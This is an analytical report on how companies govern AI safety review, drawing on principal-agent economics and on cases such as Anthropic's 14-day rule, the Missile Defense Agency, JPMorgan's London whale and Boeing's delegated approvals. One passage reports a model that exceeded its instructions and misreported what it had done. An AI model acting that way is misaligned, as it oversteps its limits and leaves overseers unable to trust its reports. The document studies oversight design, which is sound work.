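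A more serious problem is the basic model's assumption that the principal can tolerate the agent's favourite project. Aghion and Tirole accept that full delegation is a poor choice when the agent could impose a very bad decision, and a release that might cause a catastrophe is surely such a case. They also describe a compromise in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the activity later at some loss. That could work for an AI model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for one that the company has published for anyone to download.

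### Delegating to a biased expert

Advice can also lose information when the expert and the boss want different things. The expert has a reason to exaggerate, and the boss, knowing this, discounts what the expert says. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked when the boss would do better to let the expert decide.

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of advice gives a simple version of the problem. The executive's ideal strictness for an AI model's safeguards is θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 (no safeguards) to 1 (the strictest possible). Only the safety team knows θ. If the company chooses strictness y, the executive's loss is (y − θ)² and the team's loss is (y − θ − d)², so the team always wants safeguards that are stricter than the executive's ideal by d. If the team decides, it sets y = θ + d, and the executive loses d², which is 0.01 when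 d = 0.1.

If the team only advises, it cannot credibly report the exact value of θ, because the executive would expect it to have inflated the number. With d = 0.1, the most informative advice the executive can believe has only two messages. The team reports "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the executive responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the team would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. The executive's average loss is about 0.031, three times what it would be if the team decided. Some models are released with safeguards that are much too weak or much too strict.

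On these assumptions, the executive should delegate as long as d is below about 0.29. Above that, the executive does better by ignoring the team and always choosing 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Dessein shows more generally that a boss should delegate to a better-informed expert unless their disagreement is too large compared with the boss's uncertainty.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert usually leaves the boss worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict between them is extreme. An expert who fears a veto may propose whatever will be approved, so the boss learns less of what the expert knows. Of the results discussed here, this is the most direct challenge to a second release gate. It would suggest that a moderately overcautious safety team should decide alone, and that making the team bargain with a board will lead to worse safeguards.

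But the result depends on the boss knowing how biased the expert is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait's *Communication breakdown* makes the bias uncertain and finds that keeping control and asking for advice can then be better. Capture creates this kind of uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the team is honest, with d = 0.1, and a 30% chance that it is captured and always chooses no safeguards (y = 0). The executive's average loss from delegating is then 0.107 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1/3). That is worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the team, so keeping control is better even if the team's advice is worthless. Delegating becomes worse than ignoring the team once the chance of capture exceeds about 23%.

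Related papers give further reasons to leave the decision with someone else. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns which action is best for the expert, but one who must persuade someone else can have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, which adds an intermediary, a minister does better at some levels of disagreement by hearing from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias than by delegating. By that logic, a cautious safety team might report to the board through a commercially minded executive, though most safety staff would probably think this made their reports easy to suppress.

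Several of the assumptions fit AI safety badly. The expert in the model knows the truth, whereas a safety team has only imperfect tests. With squared losses, safeguards that are too strict are exactly as bad as safeguards that are too weak by the same amount, which is wrong if weak safeguards can lead to mass deaths. Most importantly, success in these models is defined by what the boss wants. If executives are too eager to launch, a team that seems biased to them may be about right for the public. That strengthens the case for giving the safety team a veto and against letting executives overrule it.

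### Collusion between reviewers and the people they review

In Dessein's model, the expert's bias is given. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; published version 1986) looks at how a supervisor can become biased. He considers a three-level hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. In his main example, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

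If the owner can see every payment, a flat wage is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer has no reason to lie. The owner can then reward or penalise the worker on the basis of those reports. If the worker can reward the engineer in secret, the two do better by underreporting the faults and sharing the gain. In this extreme case the engineer is no use to the owner, who would not hire one. Tirole expected the secret rewards to be mostly non-monetary. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, where foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little.

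Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, sets out a simple formal version. Let U be what the agent would lose from an honest report. The agent can offer the supervisor favours costing up to U, but favours are an inefficient form of payment, so they are worth only kU to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. To get the truth, the principal must offer a reward W for revealing it that is at least as good:

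W ≥ kU

If there is something to find and the supervisor finds proof of it with probability p, the principal saves p(1 − k)U on average, before subtracting the supervisor's wages. As k approaches 1, the saving falls to zero, even if the supervisor always finds proof.

For a safety team, U is what the product side would lose if the team held back a launch. Suppose the launch bonuses come to $1 million and a reviewer values each dollar's worth of favours at 20 cents (k = 0.2). Reporting the danger must then be worth at least $200,000 to the reviewer. Few companies would pay bounties that large, and a company that did might get many false alarms. Suzuki avoids this problem by assuming that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. That assumption offers little reassurance here, because test results need so much interpretation. Smaller launch bonuses would reduce U, and rules against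 accepting favours would reduce k.

Tirole concluded from his model that long relationships make collusion easier, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also argued that organisations rely on impersonal rules because a supervisor with less discretion has less to offer in a collusive deal. Both ideas could apply to a safety team, but regularly replacing the reviewers would lose the expertise that justified their power, and fixed rules may not cover a danger that nobody has seen before.

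Bribery is probably not the main worry at an AI company, but Acemoglu showed in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* that a monitor and an agent can collude without any side deal. The monitor has to expect future benefits from the relationship, and the agent has to have influence over those benefits and a credible threat to use it. A safety team that depends on the product division for computing time is in a similar position.

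Collusion can also happen before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies supervisors who accept a payment to stop looking, and finds that the principal can ignore this problem if looking is cheap and likely to produce information. Testing an advanced AI model for hidden abilities is often expensive and unlikely to produce information, and an auditor can't find a bad result if nobody ran the test.

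In all these models, an agent knows the awkward truth and wants to hide it. But the developers of an AI model may not know whether it is dangerous. If developers and reviewers both mistakenly believe it is safe, perhaps because they trained together and talk every day, there is no conspiracy to break up, and rewarding bad news won't produce evidence that nobody has.

### The internal auditor and the external auditor

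*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor. An internal auditor costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive but never colludes. The best contract may be to rely on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

The following arithmetic is much simpler than their model, but it shows how random checks can work. Suppose an honest internal report would cost the manager F. An external auditor, who always finds the truth, follows up with probability q, and an internal auditor caught lying loses P. The manager will pay at most (1 − q)F for a false report, because it is worthless if the external auditor turns up. The internal auditor won't accept less than qP. Collusion therefore stops paying when

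qP > (1 − q)F, or equivalently q > F / (F + P)

If the internal auditor stands to lose four times as much as the manager, the external auditor needs to check slightly more than one case in five. Doubling the manager's penalty raises this to slightly more than one in three, because the manager now has more reason to offer a bribe.

Kofman and Lawarrée's own model has the same feature, and they conclude that the heaviest possible punishment is not desirable. If an AI company fired every product head whose model failed a safety review, product heads would have a strong incentive to make sure that the review found nothing. But the punishment can't be too light either, because Kofman and Lawarrée find auditors useful only when the auditors have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

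This suggests that outside checks on a random sample of releases could keep a safety team's reviewers honest, using far fewer resources than a second approval for every release. However, random checks deter only people who know they are doing something wrong. If outsiders check one release in five, they will miss an honest mistake four times out of five, while a board that reviews every release has a chance to catch it.

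Two corruptible reviewers may be able to police each other when no incorruptible outsider is available. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée have two supervisors report separately on the same agent. If both lie, each keeps a bribe. If only one lies, the liar keeps the bribe but is punished, and the honest supervisor gets a reward. Neither gains by lying, whatever the other does, as long as the punishment is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe. But the supervisors must not be able to talk to each other, and the scheme is weaker if the same people meet repeatedly. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for a safety team and a release board at the same company, which would talk all the time and meet again at the next launch.

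*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), by the same economists, considers an auditor who may be honest or dishonest when the principal can't tell which, a situation similar to the 30% chance of capture in the worked example. Preventing collusion means paying honest auditors to refuse bribes they would have refused anyway, so it can be cheaper to tolerate some dishonesty. This reasoning is sensible when the losses are money and average out over many audits, but it is a poor guide when one bad release could do irreversible harm.

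Random audits are also difficult to promise credibly. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that the principal may no longer benefit from paying for an audit by the time it is due, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who claims to audit at random really does. An AI company facing a launch deadline would be similarly tempted to skip the audit, which is a reason for someone outside management to choose which releases to audit.

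The assumption in Kofman and Lawarrée's model that is least likely to hold is that external auditors never collude. Companies usually choose and pay their outside reviewers, and a field experiment in Gujarat, India, found that pollution auditors in this position often misreported what they saw. An outside reviewer who hopes for next year's contract resembles the model's internal auditor more than its external one.

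## How exemptions widen and missions drift

A safety team can gain power without anyone deciding to give it more. An exemption for urgent security fixes can grow to cover other work if the team decides which projects qualify, and management may well leave that decision to the team because nobody else knows the projects as well. Once other departments notice that security work moves faster, they may start to describe their own projects as security work or ask the team to take them on. As more work passes under the exemption, less reaches the ordinary reviewers, who would be the most likely to notice that the exemption was being applied too broadly.

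Suppose the first exempt project is entirely about security, and the team allows each later project if it resembles the one before. If each is 5% less about security than the last, the fourteenth later project is less than half about security (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), though no single decision looks like a breach. If the team instead measured every project against the original purpose and refused any that was less than 80% about security, it would refuse the fifth later project (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

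### Goal displacement and co-optation

Sociologists studied this kind of change long before AI companies existed. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, Robert Merton described how organisations adopt rules to achieve some end and then reward staff for following them. Officials plan their careers around promotions and pensions that depend on good conduct, and following the rules gradually becomes their goal. Merton called this the displacement of goals and thought it made officials timid and rigid.

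Stretching an exemption and applying rules too rigidly both begin with sorting cases into categories, though they seem like opposite faults. Merton noted that general rules require officials to assign each case to a category and treat it accordingly. Under an exemption, the category determines how much scrutiny a project gets. A team can correctly conclude that a project meets the definition of safety work without ever asking whether it makes anything safer. Merton's theory also predicts a more ordinary failure, in which the team keeps running the tests in its framework after the models have outgrown them, because its managers count finished tests.

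Philip Selznick's 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) changed its aims to keep its allies. The US government created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The TVA needed local support, so it ran its farming programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers. These allies then gained influence over the rest of its work. The TVA backed away from keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and sided against other federal agencies that were helping poorer farmers.

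Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat to its stability. Sometimes the newcomers get a visible role but little power. In the TVA's farming programme they got real power that nobody openly acknowledged, and policy changed as a result. Co-optation can end in capture, but it starts when the unit invites people in, often for good reasons. For example, a safety team that needs skilled engineers may recruit them from the research division and let them bring their projects along.

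*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's book with inspiring later scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power. But *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on open political conflict and domination. If that emphasis is right, a unit's mission may change because it lost a political conflict or received new orders, and watching the unit for small compromises would miss the main cause.

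### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule that exempts safety work. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reported that Anthropic can use the model for security work and alignment work, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, as soon as it approves the model for internal use.

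Amodei's plan is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help, and that no company should allow this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

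The exemption follows from Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A rule that held back capabilities work and safety research equally would leave safety research as far behind as before. The exemption also lets Anthropic use its strongest model to look for security holes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

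Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the rule could have a modest effect. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the same model delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and relabelling work to fit the exemption would presumably shrink the delays.

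The head start for safety researchers may also be shorter than 14 days. The 14 days run from the end of training, but exempt work can't start until the model is approved for internal use. If approval came on day 10, safety researchers would have the model to themselves for only four days, and they would have no head start if it came after day 14. The length of the head start therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic approves new models, and on whether it applies the rule to early snapshots, which its staff have in the past used before training ended.

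#### Research that serves both purposes

A great deal of research falls between safety work, such as testing whether a new model will help with biological weapons, and capabilities work, such as using that model to design a larger successor. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to get AI to do what people want, and then helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. Correcting those faults is plainly safety work, but it would also give OpenAI a better product to sell.

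Monitoring has the same problem. A program that detects cheating in an AI agent's work makes the agent safer to use, but it can also grade millions of practice tasks, and those grades can train a more capable agent. Even security work can speed up research. Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its models harder to steal. If a new model writes a replacement that also runs faster, the next training run may be quicker.

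Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, which makes classification even harder. Two researchers could run the same experiment on the same model, one to find out why it cheats and the other to raise its scores, and the rule would allow only the first, though an honest researcher may have both aims.

Anthropic's recent staff transfers make this a practical problem. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of people from teams that train and run models to security, alignment and monitoring, and plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers. This is an obvious way to get more safety work done quickly, but it also fills the exempt teams with people who know how to make models more capable and may expect to return to that work. Based on Selznick's theory, it would be worth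 checking whether their old projects move with them.

#### Who draws the line

The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capabilities for itself. According to the blog, Amodei's essay says that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but it doesn't name anyone who will check the 14 days or promise a log of the jobs that use the new model. Amodei has also argued for legislation on the grounds that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and the blog applies that argument to the rule.

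Records of computing use may not settle the matter either. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety researchers don't have separate machines that an outsider could watch, so an auditor would need to know what each job was for.

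The same paper describes a hypothetical company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the company relabelled a tenth of its capability research as safety research, the share it reports for safety would double to 10% without any new safety work. Outsiders would probably take the increase as good news.

Amodei accepts much of the case for outside checks. Deutscher reports that he wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, because otherwise the public can hardly trust what the companies say about safety. Anthropic already works with such evaluators. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see how a training method works will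 struggle to tell whether an experiment improved it.

The AI Futures Project considered the same problem in August, before Anthropic had a rule. Its *How to pace the US frontier* says that most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator would find the two very hard to separate. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from limits on the use of new models, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

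Its preferred alternative is to require publication. Companies would set aside a minimum share of their computing for safety research, starting at perhaps 5%, and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. The regulator could then check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. However, safety researchers might avoid experiments on their company's best methods, since publishing those would reveal them, and security work often can't be published. For such cases, auditors could estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its own models. The group considers this option competitive too.

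The criticism of Anthropic is fair, but the harm is easy to exaggerate. Before 30 November the company had no such waiting period. If staff relabelled every capability project as safety research, Anthropic would be back where it started, apart from any false confidence the rule had created. An exemption from a long-established check is more dangerous, because other people may depend on that check.

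### The Missile Defense Agency

The US Missile Defense Agency (MDA) is not a safety team, but it has had a broad exemption for more than two decades, and government auditors have reviewed it almost every year. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld created it from an older organisation in January 2002 and excused it from the Pentagon's usual procedures for setting requirements and buying weapons, reasoning that it should field whatever worked and make improvements later.

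Military commanders normally write down what a new weapon must do before the Pentagon runs realistic tests and buys it. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), criticised Rumsfeld for dropping these written requirements in favour of a looser approach. POGO later noted, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the agency could also skip the standard acquisition rules and the reports required of other major programmes.

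The missing reports mattered because Congress controls costs by tracking them against a baseline. An ordinary weapons programme commits to this baseline of expected cost, schedule and performance when it enters full development. If its unit cost rises far enough above the baseline, the Pentagon has to notify Congress, and a large enough overrun can end the programme. A programme that never enters this process has no baseline, so rising costs can't trigger the notification.

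#### What the auditors found

The original exemption was for development. Once a system was ready for production, one of the armed services was supposed to take over and the usual rules would apply. But in December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to deploy an initial defence by 2004, so the agency had to build and field weapons under an arrangement designed for developing them.

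The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in April 2003 that the agency was combining parts of its first system while the technology was immature and testing was limited. This might help the agency meet the president's deadline, but it made it more likely that some parts would not work.

The agency did quickly field a system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose interceptors were meant to destroy long-range missiles in space. According to a 2012 GAO report quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency developed the technology, tested the design and produced the weapons at the same time. It got a limited defence with five interceptors, then faced unexpected costs, delays, test problems and poor performance.

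The financial consequences could be large. According to SpaceNews, the first interceptors needed extensive repairs that were still going on in 2012. Problems with an improved version halted production and led to a delay of several years, and the cost of demonstrating that it worked rose from $236 million to $1 billion.

Meanwhile, Congress was finding it harder to track the agency's progress. In 2006, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that the agency's director could decide which cost changes were large enough to report to Congress. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that production and fielding were continuing with less testing than the agency had planned. According to GAO, the next review had to be more limited than earlier ones because the agency had removed key schedule and performance goals from its annual report. The agency also did not provide the total cost estimates it had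 promised for 2009.

This is close to the last step of the mechanism, in which outsiders see less as the exempt work grows. It also made the exemption harder to evaluate, because without stable goals neither critics nor defenders could show how well the agency had performed.

There is less evidence of what the exemption itself changed than the long list of problems suggests. One of the better comparisons comes from the SM-3 Block IIB, a planned naval interceptor. In 2012 the agency tentatively planned to commit to full-scale development more than a year before a preliminary design review. SpaceNews quoted GAO as saying that major programmes outside the agency generally have to complete this review first. The exemption therefore let the agency plan a step that an ordinary programme could not normally take. The Pentagon dropped the interceptor in 2013.

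#### What the defenders say

Defenders of the agency's freedom argue that threats were developing faster than the Pentagon's normal procedures could respond. North Korea was working on long-range missiles, and the United States had no defence against them. On this view, five imperfect interceptors in 2004 were better than a well-tested system ten years later. According to Shephard Media's *Missile defence acquisition process needs more tweaking, says GAO*, GAO accepted that the flexible approach had let the agency develop and field weapons quickly, but also recorded setbacks.

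Some of the agency's weapons have since worked in combat, including the SM-3 interceptors that a US warship used against Iranian missiles in April 2024. This is good evidence that the agency can produce useful weapons, but the navy's missile defence programme began before 2002, so the exemption can't be the only reason for their success. Urgency is also a stronger argument for the exemption's first few years than for the next twenty. An emergency in 2002 doesn't justify committing to development before reviewing the design in a programme that started in 2012.

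#### Narrowing the exemption

Congress and the Pentagon took back some of the freedom in stages. In 2007 the Pentagon set up a senior board to oversee missile defence. By 2011 Congress was requiring baselines for cost, schedule and performance, which gave auditors something to measure against. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) still recommended less overlap between development and production, by which time the missile defence agency had spent more than $80 billion.

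In 2020 the Pentagon restored some of the oversight that a Rumsfeld memo had removed nearly two decades earlier. It moved some important decisions from the agency's director to more senior officials and required more independent cost estimates. GAO reviewed these changes the following year and judged that they balanced risk and flexibility, but said the process for setting requirements still needed work. Spending on missile defence since 2002 had reached $174 billion.

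The agency also had difficulty handing finished systems to the armed services, and Congress was still trying to force transfers by law in 2017. The services had reason to resist because they would have to pay for the systems from their own budgets. The agency therefore kept responsibilities it was originally supposed to give up, and the special rules continued to apply to them.

#### Golden Dome

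The Pentagon is using special authority again for Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence system that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. It is supposed to protect the whole country and includes interceptors in space. In May 2025 Trump put General Michael Guetlein in charge. Guetlein was to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence instead of going through the usual chain of acquisition officials, and to have broad powers over buying and technical decisions. One advantage is that a single person is clearly responsible, which was rarely true of earlier missile defence projects.

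The ordinary rules have loosened as well. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered the abolition of its joint requirements process, the successor to the procedure that the MDA had been allowed to skip. What was exceptional in 2002 thus became closer to normal for every programme. Exemptions can spread when people compare an exempt unit with slower ones and decide that the ordinary rules are the problem. They may be right, but the change also leaves auditors without ordinary programmes to compare with the exempt one.

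By January 2026, Congress had provided more than $20 billion for Golden Dome, and the committees responsible for defence spending complained that they lacked the budget details needed to oversee it. The complaint resembles one GAO made in 2010, but this one came within a year of the programme's start. It is too early to judge the programme's cost or performance fairly.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

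A unit whose job is to reduce risk can also drift into creating it. The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, invested spare deposits and helped protect the bank from losses elsewhere. In 2012 its London traders lost about $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened. The inquiry took nine months and covered nearly 90,000 documents, according to Compliance Week.

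#### From protection to profit

The trades began in 2006 as a hedge against losses on the bank's loans. The office bought credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. A portfolio that gains when borrowers get into trouble offsets some of what the bank loses on its loans. The portfolio earned about $1 billion in 2009 and some $400 million in late 2011, when American Airlines went bankrupt.

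These profits may have changed how people at the bank thought about the portfolio. Its net size, measured by the face value of the contracts, grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. At the end of the year, management told the office to reduce the capital the bank had to hold against its positions. The simplest way was to sell, but the traders expected this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They bought offsetting contracts instead, and by the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion.

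Many of the new contracts gained value when companies' credit improved, so the portfolio would lose money under the same conditions as the bank's loans, which is the opposite of what a hedge should do. The bank kept calling it a hedge. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the bank had "mischaracterized high-risk trading as hedging" (Treasury & Risk, 2013). A written record of which assets the trades protected, and by how much, would have exposed the change, but the office had none.

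#### Limits and the new risk model

The office did have risk limits, though they applied to the office as a whole and none was specific to the portfolio. Between January and April 2012 it exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The Senate subcommittee traced several of the measures:

| Measure | What it estimates | What happened in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | The loss that the bank should not exceed on 95% of days | The office broke its limit in January; a new model then halved the figure |
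| Credit spread sensitivity | The change in value if the extra interest that borrowers pay rises by 0.01 percentage points | Twice the limit in January, and more than 11 times the limit by mid-April |
| Comprehensive risk measure | An extreme loss over a whole year | Projected a loss of $6.3 billion; a risk manager in the office called the figure "garbage" |

The first measure shows how a unit can get around a limit without openly asking for an exemption. In January the office's trading pushed the whole bank above its value-at-risk limit of $125 million, and chief executive Jamie Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. The office was also developing a new model of its own risk, and its staff pressed the bank's reviewers to approve it quickly. When the model came into use at the end of January, it cut the office's value-at-risk figure for a single day from $132 million to $66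 million, although the positions were the same.

The lower number let the traders take more risk. But the model relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and it contained errors. The bank's own inquiry reported that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank withdrew the model in May.

An AI company could make a similar mistake with a test for dangerous capabilities. If a new model fails the test shortly before launch, the team may find real faults in the test and replace it with one that the model passes. The new test might be better, but the people who want the launch have a strong reason to prefer it, so an independent reviewer should run both versions before anybody relies on the new result.

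#### Weak supervision

Senior managers heard about the bad bets for months but did little to restrain them, according to Dawn. The office's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended. The office's new chief risk officer had little experience managing risk. Ina Drew, who headed the office, did not order the traders to stop until late March.

By then the traders were also hiding the size of the losses. Banks have to estimate the current price of contracts that rarely trade, and the traders had started choosing prices near the favourable end of the plausible range. By mid-March this concealed at least $400 million in losses. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* reported that, in recordings and messages from the period, the trader at the centre of the affair was already saying there was "no hope".

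Outside supervision failed too. The bank withheld important information from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sometimes at Dimon's request, according to Treasury & Risk's account of the Senate findings. The subcommittee also criticised the regulator for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Officials didn't follow up on bank reports they had received that showed broken limits.

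The subcommittee recommended that regulators make banks identify their large internal derivatives portfolios and periodically test their hedging, according to MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Such tests would check directly for drift, by examining whether a protective unit still protects anything. A company could do the same for an exempt safety team by picking some of its projects each year and asking what danger each one reduced, and what the company would have lost if the project had gone through ordinary review.

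### Drift that would have happened anyway

Programmes that follow the ordinary rules often fail too. The F-35 fighter aircraft went through the Pentagon's standard acquisition process, yet it entered production years before testing was complete and needed expensive repairs as a result. The president's 2004 deadline would have put pressure on any agency to build missile defences before they were ready. Some of the MDA's extra costs and delays would therefore probably have occurred without an exemption.

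The exemption's effect on information is easier to establish. It let the programme run for years without a baseline and let the director decide which cost changes Congress needed to know about, neither of which would have been possible in an ordinary programme of that size. It also made it easier to start full-scale development before a design review. The special rules applied to a system for as long as the agency kept it, so they came to cover production and fielding as well as development. The president's order and the services' reluctance to take over systems both contributed to that expansion, so the agency's own ambition is only one explanation.

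JPMorgan's case is weaker evidence against exemptions than it first appears. The bank never formally excused the office from its risk limits, and the traders broke those limits openly. Traders with past profits and a losing position have often taken larger risks in units that nobody thought of as protective. The office's purpose did earn it the benefit of the doubt. Managers and regulators who believed its trades were insurance had less reason to ask why the trades were growing so fast, and the bank could describe them to the public as hedging.

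That benefit of the doubt is probably the bigger danger for safety teams at AI companies. A written exemption can expire or have a narrow scope, and an auditor can check the work against it, but a reputation for being on the side of safety has no such limits. If a safety team asks for more computing power, earlier access to a model or permission to skip a review, colleagues may feel awkward about refusing, and the request may never appear in a record of exemptions.

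Anthropic's 14-day rule is too new to have drifted. Research that serves both safety and capabilities existed before the rule and would continue without it, but the exemption from the waiting period gives researchers a reason to label such projects as safety work, because they can then use the company's best model up to two weeks early. If the period grows to the 60 or 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress, the label will be several times as valuable, and the company will have more reason to let someone else decide who gets it.

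## How a team that approves releases is captured

A company pays its release reviewers, picks their managers, decides their promotions and sets their deadlines. Each of these can make approving a release easier than refusing it, so people who want a launch rarely need to bribe or threaten the reviewers. The best-documented case is Boeing, where about 1,500 employees have approved parts of the company's own aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

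### Boeing's delegated approvals

The FAA must approve the design of a new American aircraft before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the inspecting, testing and approving. It used to appoint these people individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to a company. The company forms a unit of its own employees, who act for the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the rules and are supposed to do so independently of the company.

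Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing appointed and managed the members of its unit with little involvement from the FAA. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 approval tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom only 24 were engineers, or one for about every 60 Boeing representatives.

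Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, a system that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, and members of the company's unit signed off on the final design.

Boeing's unit had nearly sole authority to approve the tasks that the FAA had delegated. The FAA still certified the design as a whole, but its engineers knew little about some of the work behind it.

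### Appointment and dismissal

A manager who chooses the reviewers can pick people who seldom object, without ever asking them to do anything improper. The power to remove reviewers is a cruder form of control. Under the FAA's older system, the agency appointed representatives and could remove those who approved bad work. Boeing later took over the appointments, so the representatives had to satisfy Boeing. One engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that fear of losing their livelihood had kept representatives honest under the older system, and that this check was gone.

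Before the crashes, the FAA had found that some members of the unit were representing Boeing's interests when they should have represented the agency's. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing agreed that the people in the unit's top two jobs would not advocate for the company.

An investigator could look for retaliatory dismissals by checking how many reviewers lost their posts within a year of refusing to approve a release, and whether their successors approved it. Bias is much harder to spot when managers choose agreeable reviewers from the start, because those reviewers have no refusals on record. The best evidence may be a list of the qualified candidates whom managers passed over.

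### Pay, shares and budgets

Boeing pays the salaries and benefits of its unit's members. After the crashes, it separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions. An expert panel ordered by Congress examined the new arrangement. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) found that managers now had fewer opportunities to retaliate against members of the unit, but could still do so through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs.

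The panel also looked at Boeing executives' incentives. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022, so they had little financial reason to welcome a reviewer's objection.

Shares can affect a reviewer's judgement even if nobody retaliates. Suppose a reviewer owns $5 million of the company's shares, and blocking a release would cut the share price by 2%. Blocking the release would cost the reviewer $100,000. The shares also give the reviewer something to lose from a disaster, which is the usual argument for letting safety staff own them. But even if a disaster would make the shares worthless, the reviewer would be better off financially approving the release as long as the chance of disaster was below 2%. Most people would find a 1% chance of mass deaths intolerable, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

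A company could look for retaliation through pay by comparing the pay rises of reviewers who refused approvals with those of reviewers who granted them. Share ownership is easier to check because the company has a register, which it could show to an auditor without publishing.

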